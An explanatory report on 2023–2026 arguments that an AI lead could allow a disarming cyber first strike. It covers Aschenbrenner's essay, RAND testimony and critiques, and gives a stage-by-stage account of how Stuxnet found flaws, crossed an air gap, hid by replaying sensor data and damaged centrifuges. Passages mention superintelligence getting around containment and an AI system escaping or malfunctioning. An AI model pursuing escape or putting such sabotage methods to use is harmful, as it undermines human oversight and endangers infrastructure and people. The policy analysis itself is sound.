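# Published arguments that a lead in AI would allow a decisive cyber first strike, 2023 to 2026

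## What a disarming cyber strike would have to do

A disarming cyber strike is a surprise attack through computer networks that aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate. No state is publicly known to have carried one out. Since 2023, strategists, forecasters, officials and heads of AI companies have argued that a country far enough ahead in AI could do it. Its AI systems would find weaknesses in a rival's computers faster than the rival could repair them, and the country would use those weaknesses to disable the rival's forces before the rival could respond.

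Most of the vocabulary for describing a disarming cyber strike comes from Cold War writing about surprise nuclear attack. The public record on state hacking is thinner because governments keep these operations secret. Stuxnet, which damaged an Iranian uranium plant more than fifteen years ago, is still one of the best-documented cases of physical sabotage by malware.

### First strikes and second strikes

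The University of Illinois' *Nuclear Policy Terms*, a course glossary, defines a first strike as attacking an adversary before the adversary attacks. The definition doesn't cover how well the attack works, which is what strategists worried about. If the victim still has working bombers and missiles, the attacker has started a nuclear war without winning it. The victim's ability to retaliate after such an attack is called its second-strike capability.

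Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence meant "a capability to strike second". Even a large arsenal might deter nobody, because one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. He thought that Washington had confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first, and so kept ordering more bombers and rockets.

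Herman Kahn, also at RAND, brought these ideas to a wide public. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory, according to *Herman Kahn at RAND*, a profile from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, quotes a passage in which he warned that when both sides are vulnerable, even a minor crisis or accident could touch off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". That fear could start a war, because each side has reason to strike first if it suspects that the other is about to.

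Later writers usually also credit Kahn with the phrase "splendid first strike", meaning a first strike so complete that no effective retaliation follows. This standard is hard to meet, and how hard depends on what the victim could retaliate with.

### Stuxnet, step by step

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The security company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Its apparent target was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which used centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders) to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Security researchers analyzed the code, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were counting the centrifuges at the time, so outsiders know something about both the attack and its result.

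**Finding a flaw.** A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the fullest early analysis of the code, counted four flaws in Microsoft software that were unpatched when Stuxnet used them. At least two had already appeared elsewhere. Other malware had used one in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009, about seventeen months before Microsoft repaired it.

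However, flaws in Windows only give access to ordinary computers. The attackers also had to understand the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, each of which has its own configuration. Symantec therefore supposed that they had first obtained the plant's design documents. An earlier version of the worm indicates how much they knew. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues showed in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it looked for device labels matching the naming of the halls at Natanz, and that it expected centrifuges in groups of 164, in 15 stages with a set maximum for each stage.

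**Building an exploit.** An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Symantec reasoned that the builders of Stuxnet would have needed a replica of the target plant's control equipment to test their exploit. The equivalent for computer networks is a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attacks. Symantec estimated that the full cycle took perhaps six months and five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, but labelled the estimate speculation.

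The whole campaign took far longer. McDonald and colleagues found that someone had registered Stuxnet's control servers in November 2005. A copy of the worm reached a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and the later, more aggressive versions date from June 2009 to April 2010. If the registration marks the start, about four years passed before Stuxnet did the damage it is known for. In that time the attackers also switched from closing valves to changing the speed of the centrifuges, which McDonald and colleagues took as a hint that closing the valves had not achieved everything the attackers wanted. Anyone who expects AI to shorten such a timetable has to explain which of these jobs it would speed up. Writing code is a more obvious candidate than stealing blueprints or building a replica.

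An attacker must gain and keep access, a working foothold inside the target system, before causing any effect. The control systems at Natanz had an air gap, meaning no physical connection to outside networks. Stuxnet probably crossed it on a removable drive that an employee or contractor carried in. Symantec traced some 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Those ten occurred between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers compiled the code.

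The air gap also meant that the target computers were unlikely to have an outside connection, so the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm and let it act alone. They probably could not choose when it acted. Sabotage can succeed without that control, but not an attack that needs a whole military to fail in the same hour.

**Staying hidden.** Stuxnet hid its altered code from engineers who looked for it, and it shut off the alarms that would have signalled a change in centrifuge speed. The 2007 version recorded normal readings and replayed them to the control system while it closed valves. It attacked only six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in a hall. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggested one possible reason, which was to damage many centrifuges without destroying so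 many that the operators grew suspicious. If so, the attackers accepted less damage to keep the attack hidden.

Stuxnet's operators still failed to keep it secret. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines, about 60 percent of them in Iran. An exploit quickly becomes less useful once defenders have seen it. Within three months of VirusBlokAda's report, Verisign had revoked the two stolen certificates that made the worm's files look legitimate, and Microsoft had patched both of the flaws that outsiders had previously used or described.

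**Triggering the effect.** Later versions of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges' motors. In the sequence that Symantec deciphered best, the worm drove them towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then restored the normal 1,064. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that the aluminium rotor of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge can stand about 1,400 to 1,432 hertz before it flies apart. They doubted that 15 minutes was long enough to reach 1,410 hertz, but thought the speeds attained might still destroy the machines.

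Albright and colleagues inferred from the inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the peak of 8,692. In the worst-hit hall, 11 of 18 cascades were out of action by February 2010. The link to Stuxnet is only a reasonable inference, because they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers the worm targeted, and centrifuges of this type often broke. Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures at up to ten percent a year. If the worm was responsible, it caused roughly as much breakage in a few months as would normally occur in a bad year.

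A disarming cyber strike would have to do damage that outlasts repair, and Stuxnet did poorly at this. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, reported that hundreds of new centrifuges arrived to replace the lost ones. Six cascades in the damaged hall were still idle in August 2010, but the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and held steady afterwards. Output stayed well below what the centrifuges could in principle produce, and Iran was using more raw material to make the same amount of product, so Stuxnet may have done harm that the output figures didn't show. By February 2011 Albright and his co-authors had concluded that the worm had helped to slow the programme but had failed to stop the stockpiling. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work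 goes on* (2011) summarised their update.

The attack took years to prepare and affected a tenth of the machines at one plant, and the victim kept producing throughout. This falls far short of a disarming strike, but it doesn't establish the limit of what hacking can do. The attackers may have wanted a quiet delay, and if so they partly got one.

### Three targets

What a disarming cyber strike would have to do depends on which of the rival's forces it is meant to disable. People who write about AI and war often switch between three answers without saying so.

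The narrowest target is the rival's ability to retaliate by cyber means: its hackers, their tools, and their existing access to the attacker's networks. Success would let the attacker keep hacking without being hacked in return. Part of the work would be defensive, because the attacker would have to find and close the rival's footholds in its own networks. The rival would keep every aircraft, ship and warhead, and could retaliate with those. RAND's Jim Mitre was referring to this target in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* when he told US senators of a "splendid first cyber strike". In the written testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2025), that strike disables "a retaliatory cyber strike".

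A larger target is the rival's conventional forces and the infrastructure behind them, such as communications, air defences, supply systems and electricity. Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that a modified Stuxnet could shut down large portions of a national power grid. The attack would succeed if it stopped the rival's armed forces from fighting as an organised body for long enough that the attacker could take advantage, whether by landing troops, destroying the stalled units with ordinary weapons or extracting a surrender. Even partial success would be useful, because an air defence network that fails for one night may decide a campaign. But a nuclear-armed victim would still have its nuclear weapons and a strong reason to threaten to use them.

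A cyber strike that disables only part of a rival's arsenal may not prevent nuclear retaliation at all. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side deters the other by being able to destroy its society. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says this requires at minimum that enough warheads survive any surprise attack to destroy the opponent's cities and civilian industry. A strike could disable nine tenths of a large arsenal and still leave enough warheads to do that. If a rival has 20 separate launch units and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. This calculation doesn't apply if the units share a single software flaw, since they may all fail together, or one repair may save them all.

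A cyber attack would also leave most warheads and missiles physically intact. It might disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The victim would regain its deterrent once it restored those links, so the attacker would have to keep them down indefinitely, or destroy the weapons or force a surrender before they were restored. The operators at Natanz had months to recover and no missiles to fire, whereas a nuclear state might need only one working channel to one submarine to retaliate.

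### The AI terms

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". Most authors in this debate use the term in much the same way and include hacking among the tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either, so it is hard to say when a forecast that depends on one of them has come true.

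An intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965, is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It could increase the advantage a state gets from an AI lead, which is how far its best AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months or years. A six-month lead may normally amount to a somewhat better product, but during an intelligence explosion it could be the difference between a capable hacking tool and one that the rival's defenders cannot understand at all.

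A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A disarming cyber strike is one proposed way to gain this advantage. A strike that removed only a rival's hackers would fall well short of it, and a state might conceivably gain it without hacking, through new weapons or sheer economic power.

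### Four questions to ask of each text

Anyone who meets a claim of this kind can put four questions to its author.

- *What would the strike disable?* A sentence about "a military" may or may not include its nuclear weapons.
- *By what means?* Finding flaws quickly takes care of one step in the Stuxnet sequence and leaves the others to explain. Some authors also count drones or missile defences alongside hacking, and then the cyber strike is carrying only part of the claim.
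- *With how large a lead?* Some authors name a number of months, and others write only of being "ahead".
- *On what evidence?* The answer may be a measured result, a historical case or an expert's judgement. In a scenario it may be an event that the author has simply written into the story.

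## Aschenbrenner's claim that superhuman hacking could shut down a military

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote one of the most widely read arguments that AI will decide the military balance. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay, he predicted that AI systems would take over AI research, improve until they were far smarter than people, and give their owners complete dominance over countries without them. The essay's two chapters on superintelligence and military power contain four sentences on hacking a military, plus an aside about switching off nuclear weapons from a distance.

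Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than its makers. According to Fortune (2025), the company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He blames a memo he wrote criticising its security, but OpenAI denies that the criticism led to his departure. He released the essay on 4 June 2024 and, as Lawfare noted, was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. He therefore gains if investors come to share his view of AI, though a spokesperson for the fund says he has almost all his own wealth in it.

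### From automated research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner starts with AI research, which he thinks AI could take over early because all of the work happens on a computer. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues from simple extrapolation that AI would match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

He then estimates that there would be 100 million automated researchers. He expects tens of millions of AI chips to be running by 2027, and calculates from 2024 prices that they could generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is the output of roughly 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million, then halves it because he sets aside half the chips for experiments.

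Aschenbrenner argues that automated AI researchers would start an intelligence explosion. He estimates that better algorithms had been making AI about three times as efficient each year, so ten years at that pace would multiply efficiency by about 100,000. He thinks the automated researchers could fit those ten years into one. He assumes that about a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, which he calls conservative.

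Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most serious obstacle, because all the automated researchers would have to run their experiments on the same chips. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that universities already have tens of thousands of AI researchers who contribute little to progress at the leading companies, and argued that this is because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them were working on the wrong problems, and that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. He expects the step from automated researchers to superintelligence to take about a year, but also sketches a slower path that ends around 2029.

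In the last step, superintelligence produces weapons. A billion automated scientists and engineers would do a century of military research in less than a decade, and robot factories would build what they designed. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. He still thinks that within a few years any military without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed.

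Hacking could come earlier in this sequence than the other weapons, because a superintelligence could start looking for ways into a rival's computers as soon as it existed, without waiting for factories to build a robot army. That may be why Aschenbrenner makes his boldest claim about hacking when discussing the shortest AI lead.

### The four sentences on hacking

In the chapter on competition with China, Aschenbrenner predicts "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force". He lists this with robot armies and drone swarms as products of the compressed century of research, and adds that weapons nobody can yet imagine will matter more. Crippling "much of" a force could win a conventional war but might not disarm a nuclear power.

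Aschenbrenner writes that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, and the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone has deployed them broadly. His examples are hacking that "could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries", small drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader with death, and engineered bioweapons. The hacking claim might cover nuclear forces too, since a military that had completely shut down could not launch its missiles. But Aschenbrenner doesn't say that it does, and when he discusses nuclear forces directly he proposes other methods.

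The other two sentences are in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. In one, Aschenbrenner suggests that early superintelligence might be enough for an overwhelming advantage because "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries". He doesn't describe the scheme.

Aschenbrenner also argues that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government, partly because the AI systems could hack "any undefended military, election, television, etc. system". The word "undefended" makes this claim much narrower, since armed forces try to defend the networks they fight with.

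Aschenbrenner doesn't explain in any of the four sentences how the attack would work. The closest he comes is predicting, in the same chapter, that superintelligence will find exploits too subtle for any human to notice. That would help with the first two stages of an operation like Stuxnet, finding a flaw and building an exploit. He doesn't discuss how the attacker would gain access to thousands of separate military systems, keep that access without being noticed, make the systems all fail at the same time or stop the victim from restoring them.

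Aschenbrenner might reply that nobody can specify in advance what a far more intelligent attacker would do. He illustrates this with a video of someone finishing the computer game Minecraft in 20 seconds by means that most players can't follow. This is a fair reason to expect surprises, but a planner can't tell from it whether those surprises would disable one headquarters or an entire military.

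### The evidence he cites

Aschenbrenner gives no source for his claims about hacking a military. None of the four sentences has a footnote. In the PDF edition, the only link on the page with the "cripple" sentence goes to a study of AI and economic growth, and the only link on the page with the "shut down" sentence goes to a post on X.

He does cite real hacks in another chapter, where he warns that China could steal American AI companies' secrets. They include Stuxnet, spyware that can take over an iPhone using only its phone number, access to the systems of nuclear power plants, and the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He also writes that states find dozens of zero-day vulnerabilities a year, and that these take seven years on average to detect. If so, an attacker could stockpile flaws for use on a single day, which would help the case for a disarming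 cyber strike.

However, Aschenbrenner uses the list only to show that states are good at spying, and most of the entries are thefts or break-ins. A spy can succeed by copying files from one badly guarded office, but a disarming strike has to work against nearly every target.

Elsewhere he writes that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme. This would support the hacking claims if true, but he asserts it in passing while discussing how a company might contain its own AI. He also recommends using automated researchers to strengthen security, which a rival only a few months behind might be able to do too.

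### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War to support his wider claim about military dominance. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the US-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

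In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost nearly 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner spoke of a 100:1 kill ratio and put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Under his forecast, a century of research would take less than a decade, so each year of lead would be worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

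The figures do support one part of his argument, that an army can lose badly to an opponent of similar size whose equipment is better but not miraculous. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition had already built all of this equipment and issued it to its troops. A country with a two-year lead in research would still have to manufacture its new weapons, which is why his argument depends on the robot factories. The comparison therefore gives little support to his claim that a lead of mere months might be enough.

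The Gulf War supports the claim about hacking even less, because hacking isn't among the advantages he credits for the coalition's victory. The coalition also physically destroyed its targets, including 3,000 Iraqi tanks, whereas a tank disabled by hacking is still intact, and its crew may get it working again by reinstalling software.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons either. A nuclear-armed government losing that badly could have launched its missiles on the first day of the hundred-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner's other example, an Iranian attack on Israel, shows how few missiles a defense can afford to miss in a nuclear war. He writes that Iran fired 300 missiles and that the defenders intercepted "99%" of them. Letting three missiles through is a very good result if they carry conventional warheads, but three nuclear missiles could ruin three cities.

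### How he would destroy a nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence could also destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival used it. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and mobile land-based missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the country, locate the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Missile defence would intercept any missiles the victim still launched, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each one. He described a similar attack to Patel, with mosquito-sized drones.

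Aschenbrenner's case for defeating a nuclear power depends on finding weapons and physically destroying or intercepting them. He mentions "remotely deactivating all the nukes" only afterwards, in brackets, as an example of the entirely new kinds of technology that his argument has not yet counted. He also associates defeating a nuclear power with a lead of a couple of years, but mentions a lead of only months when he writes about hacking that shuts militaries down. Anyone who cites *Situational Awareness* to support the idea of a cyber strike that disarms a nuclear power is therefore relying on the bracketed remark or on a generous reading of "shut down".

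In a paper on international security, OpenAI also used submarines to illustrate how AI could compress military research. In its example, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, which would produce a century of advances by 2040. Submarines might then become easier to find without anyone hacking them.

Aschenbrenner also writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. In a footnote, he explains that countries will want to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. The country falling behind would then have the most reason to attack, so the remark is easy to misread as being about a disarming cyber strike, which the leader would carry out.

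### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) accept much of the argument about conventional war. They find it easy to imagine the first country with AGI defeating any other in ordinary combat and setting "100 million Alan Turings" on its adversaries' cyber defences. But they doubt that this advantage would extend to nuclear weapons.

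They interpret Aschenbrenner's nuclear claim as one about sensors and drones. They respond that the United States hides the locations of its nuclear weapons and divides them among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. AI may greatly improve detection, but physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater and still be usable for detection.

Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear weapons are old and simple technology. The first bombs contained no computers, and modern missiles use microprocessors for guidance but could work with technology from the 1950s. They write that the weapons have no network connections and that nobody can hack them directly. They allow that advanced AI might hack the NC3 systems that transmit launch orders, but they don't examine how such an attack would work.

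They also expect nuclear states to react as the threat grows. A government could let more people order a launch, so that killing its leader would achieve less. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically, perhaps whenever it stops receiving a coded instruction not to. An attacker who cut the communications of a country with that kind of system would trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The measures would also take time, so they offer less protection if the leader in AI needs only a few months.

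Goldstein and Salib think the loser of the AI race would be worse off even if deterrence survives. The winner could fight and win proxy wars, because a threat of nuclear war over a distant conflict would not be credible. The United States might lose its ability to police the world but still be able to defend its own territory. The winner would have some dominance, but much less than Aschenbrenner predicts.

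### Reception in Washington

The essay spread quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised its claims in a numbered list on 23 June, less than three weeks after publication. Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes her as calling it "an excellent and important read". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune he sensed that this was the document some general would read before deciding that it "requires action".

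Officials seem to have been interested in Aschenbrenner's ideas for reasons other than hacking. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had captured the prevailing feeling that the United States needed to beat China and take AI security more seriously. An expert on AI governance said that the ideas were already widely accepted inside the leading AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner had presented them well.

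Some critics thought the essay would help bring about the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. *The AI guys meet national security*, published a week after the essay, argues that a country that expects to be immune to nuclear attack has less reason not to start a war. Aaronson worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them.

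It is hard to tell how much the essay changed policy. Pimpale credits it with much of the attention that AI policy writers now give to decisive strategic advantage, and notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also describes a race for global dominance. Similar language is weak evidence of influence when the ideas were already circulating. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading AI companies, and it has not done so. Dubach adds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have moved US policy away from the security response Aschenbrenner forecast.

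## RAND's "splendid first cyber strike" and the dispute over first-mover advantage

On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, presented a narrower version of Aschenbrenner's argument to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He said that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", RAND's term for a sudden AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive military edge, and he used a cyber strike as his example. Other authors writing for RAND have since disagreed about how much the first owner would gain and for how long.

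### The wording of Mitre's claim

Mitre drew his testimony from a paper of the same title that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published in February 2025. He began with a thought experiment in which, within the next few years, a leading AI company announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers "at the touch of a button", each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre thought this could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. He did not predict which side would benefit, and the same model could be used to search a rival's software for flaws or to repair one's own country's software.

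The thought experiment assumes less capable AI than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. Aschenbrenner expected 100 million automated researchers, who would go on to build a superintelligence. Mitre's programmers are only as good as the best human programmers, and the danger comes from having so many of them at once.

Mitre then listed five problems that AGI poses for national security, starting with wonder weapons. His example was a capability that finds and exploits weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences so well that it provides a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". Mitre borrows "splendid" from nuclear strategy, but the strike he describes disables only cyber retaliation, so the target could still launch its missiles.

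The consequences he described fit this narrower reading. He wrote that such a first-mover advantage could upset the military balance "in key theaters", help dangerous capabilities spread and speed up the technological race. He didn't explain how the strike would change a regional balance, but presumably a government that no longer feared attacks on its own ports and power stations would be more willing to use its hackers in a regional war.

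Even the narrow version is demanding, because the strike must disable cyber retaliation "completely". Destroying the rival's hacking headquarters would not be enough if the rival had already hidden malware in the attacker's networks. Stuxnet, for example, acted without instructions from its operators, so disabling their computers would not have stopped it. Mitre did not say how an attacker would find all the hidden malware or know that it had.

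In a video version on RAND's website, Mitre stops after "splendid first cyber strike" and omits the clause about retaliation, and a viewer who knows the Cold War phrase could reasonably assume that he means nuclear weapons. The Washington Times reported that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for wonder weapons in cyberspace. But Mitre had offered the cyber strike as one example, and a footnote to his testimony says that the opinions are his own, not RAND's.

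Mitre drew the testimony from the February paper, so the paper presumably refers to the same target. The testimony is the better source to quote for the exact limit.

Mitre gave the senators no estimate of how likely such a weapon is. He wrote that AGI "might" enable one and that the emergence of AGI was "plausible". In the abstract of the February paper, Mitre and Predd also call AGI plausible but describe its pace as "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". Predd has since advised treating AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain, according to the notes for his interview on the podcast The Trajectory.

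Mitre also offers no evidence in his testimony that a cyber wonder weapon is possible, and he doesn't say how large an AI lead one would require. Apart from the February paper, he cites a magazine article on the future of the AI boom, another witness's testimony about losing control of AI, and a book on military innovation, which he uses to make a different point. In the video he advises the government to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead, and to experiment with AI and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". His advice to look for pathways suggests he doesn't think anyone has found one yet.

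### What a million programmers would change

The best support for Mitre's thought experiment came more than a year later from Michael Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), also written for RAND. Sulmeyer observes that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, although attackers have almost always used them tactically. He says this is because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

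Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has been the greatest limit on the strategic results of cyber operations, and that AI will ease it. He therefore expects AI, especially "agentic" AI (systems that can pursue goals with some autonomy), to significantly expand the strategic potential of these operations.

Symantec guessed that Stuxnet needed five to ten core developers, so a million programmers could form at least 100,000 such teams and, if a shortage of developers were the only obstacle, prepare that many attacks at once. Each team would still need the target's design documents, something to test on and access to the target. Sulmeyer expects AI to affect his three obstacles unequally, and a planner who wants to disable all retaliation depends heavily on overcoming the first, which is predicting what the attacks will do.

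By "strategic", Sulmeyer means broad and sustained effects, which is also a lower standard than Mitre's "completely". A blackout lasting weeks could meet his standard without reducing the victim's ability to retaliate.

### Inventing a weapon and adopting it

The second problem on Mitre's list is in some tension with the first. He told the senators that AGI might gradually shift the balance of power as armed forces adopted it, and that history suggests adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. In support, he cited *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that new military methods spread according to how much they cost and how much an armed force must reorganise to use them. The country that invents a method can therefore lose its advantage to one that changes faster.

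If that pattern holds for AI, the first country to build AGI is not guaranteed to gain an advantage from it. A wonder weapon would be an exception, because it would be so powerful that its owner could use it decisively before anyone else caught up. Mitre presents both possibilities and doesn't say which he finds more likely.

Hacking is one of the better candidates for an exception, because an existing hacking unit could start using a new AI model within days, without retraining an army. But a strike on thousands of targets would also require intelligence about each one and commanders willing to trust the plan. A better model does not automatically provide either.

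Another RAND paper, on resilience, also argues that a durable strategy for competing in a world of AI risks depends less on how countries develop models than on how and where they deploy them. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) is more open to a lasting first-mover advantage. It offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and allows that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader turn an early advantage into economic dominance. Because the framework concerns economic dominance, it is not evidence that a military lead would last.

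### Danzig's perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, accepts that being first matters but doubts that it matters for long. Danzig (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* that the US government urgently needs to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. He explained his reasoning in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

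Danzig starts from the premise that AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it. People disagree about whether repair or attack will gain more over time, but he thinks the first country to use AI well gets a "significant but perishable" advantage either way.

The country can gain this advantage defensively, by repairing its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also place exploits in an opponent's software "so that you can deter them from attacking you". Under the deterrence Danzig describes, the opponent keeps its forces but holds back because it fears what the hidden exploits might do. A disarming cyber strike would instead use the same exploits to remove the opponent's ability to respond.

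Hidden exploits make an awkward deterrent, though. The opponent must believe they exist, but announcing them gives it a reason to search its networks. Nuclear submarines have less of this problem, because a navy can show that it owns them without revealing where they are.

Danzig expects the advantage to fade because rivals copy quickly, and he cites the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi as fast followers. Once everybody has access to similar models, whoever puts them to use first can patch or attack before the other side is ready. His view is close to Horowitz's, since an American company could make a breakthrough that a foreign military exploits first. He also thinks no final victory is possible. He told ChinaTalk that AI will not end battles over cybersecurity and will be "just a new form of armament that will evolve over time".

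He is sceptical of AGI as a single event. He calls AI "spiky", meaning it improves quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He complains that officials excuse their inaction by saying AGI will change everything. In the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that worked against every biological threat. He brought in the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg to tell them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

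Events in 2026 have given his word "perishable" some support. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and that within weeks OpenAI released one that scored close to it on cybersecurity tests. The paper also cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and warns that a foreign government might close the gap sooner by stealing a model or by training its own on the outputs of an American one.

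A lead of three to seven months is short-lived, but it may still be long enough to use. Aschenbrenner thought that "mere months" might be decisive. Stuxnet, however, took about four years to prepare. A country with a six-month lead could carry out a disarming cyber strike only if AI cut all the preparation, including stealing plans and gaining access, to less than six months. Test scores also show little about what an armed force could do with a model.

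The defensive advantage may arrive more slowly than Danzig suggests. Lawfare explains how a company can first restrict a new model to selected defenders, giving them time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. But AI currently seems better at finding flaws than at developing patches, and administrators then have to install those patches without interrupting services. A rival would face the same delays, so slow patching may also prolong an attacker's advantage.

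### What Danzig wants the Pentagon to do

Danzig's recommendations mostly concern organisation. He wants more AI experts in senior government posts and more senior officers with a working knowledge of the technology. He also wants the government to invest in AI companies and exchange staff with them, and the companies to give national security more weight when they decide what to release. If they won't collaborate, he expects the government to compel them through regulation, which he doesn't favour.

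Danzig thinks the US military gives too little attention to cyber operations because no separate service argues for them. The Army concentrates on land warfare and the Navy on the sea, and each competes for money and promotions. Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, takes many of its civilian staff from the National Security Agency, an intelligence organisation, and they go back after two or three years. Danzig wants determined civilian leaders to work with open-minded officers and to promote people who understand AI. He doubts that Congress can direct this change, though it can provide or withhold the money. He says the Pentagon is well aware of AI and now needs "to get out of bed" and act on it.

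These complaints weaken any argument that an American lead in AI would by itself let the United States disarm a rival. The companies have the lead, and by Danzig's account the armed forces are poorly prepared to use it. To address this, a proposal in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, would place Pentagon liaisons at the AI companies to watch for breakthroughs. The department would then arrange a period of exclusive access before a model's public release. That could give the military a short lead over everybody else, but also make every delayed release look suspicious to a rival.

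A government that believes it could win today but not next year may also be more tempted to attack than one whose lead is secure. Danzig raises a related danger, that a country under attack by an AI system may be unable to tell whether an enemy launched the attack or the system escaped or malfunctioned. Its leaders would have to decide how to respond without knowing which had happened.

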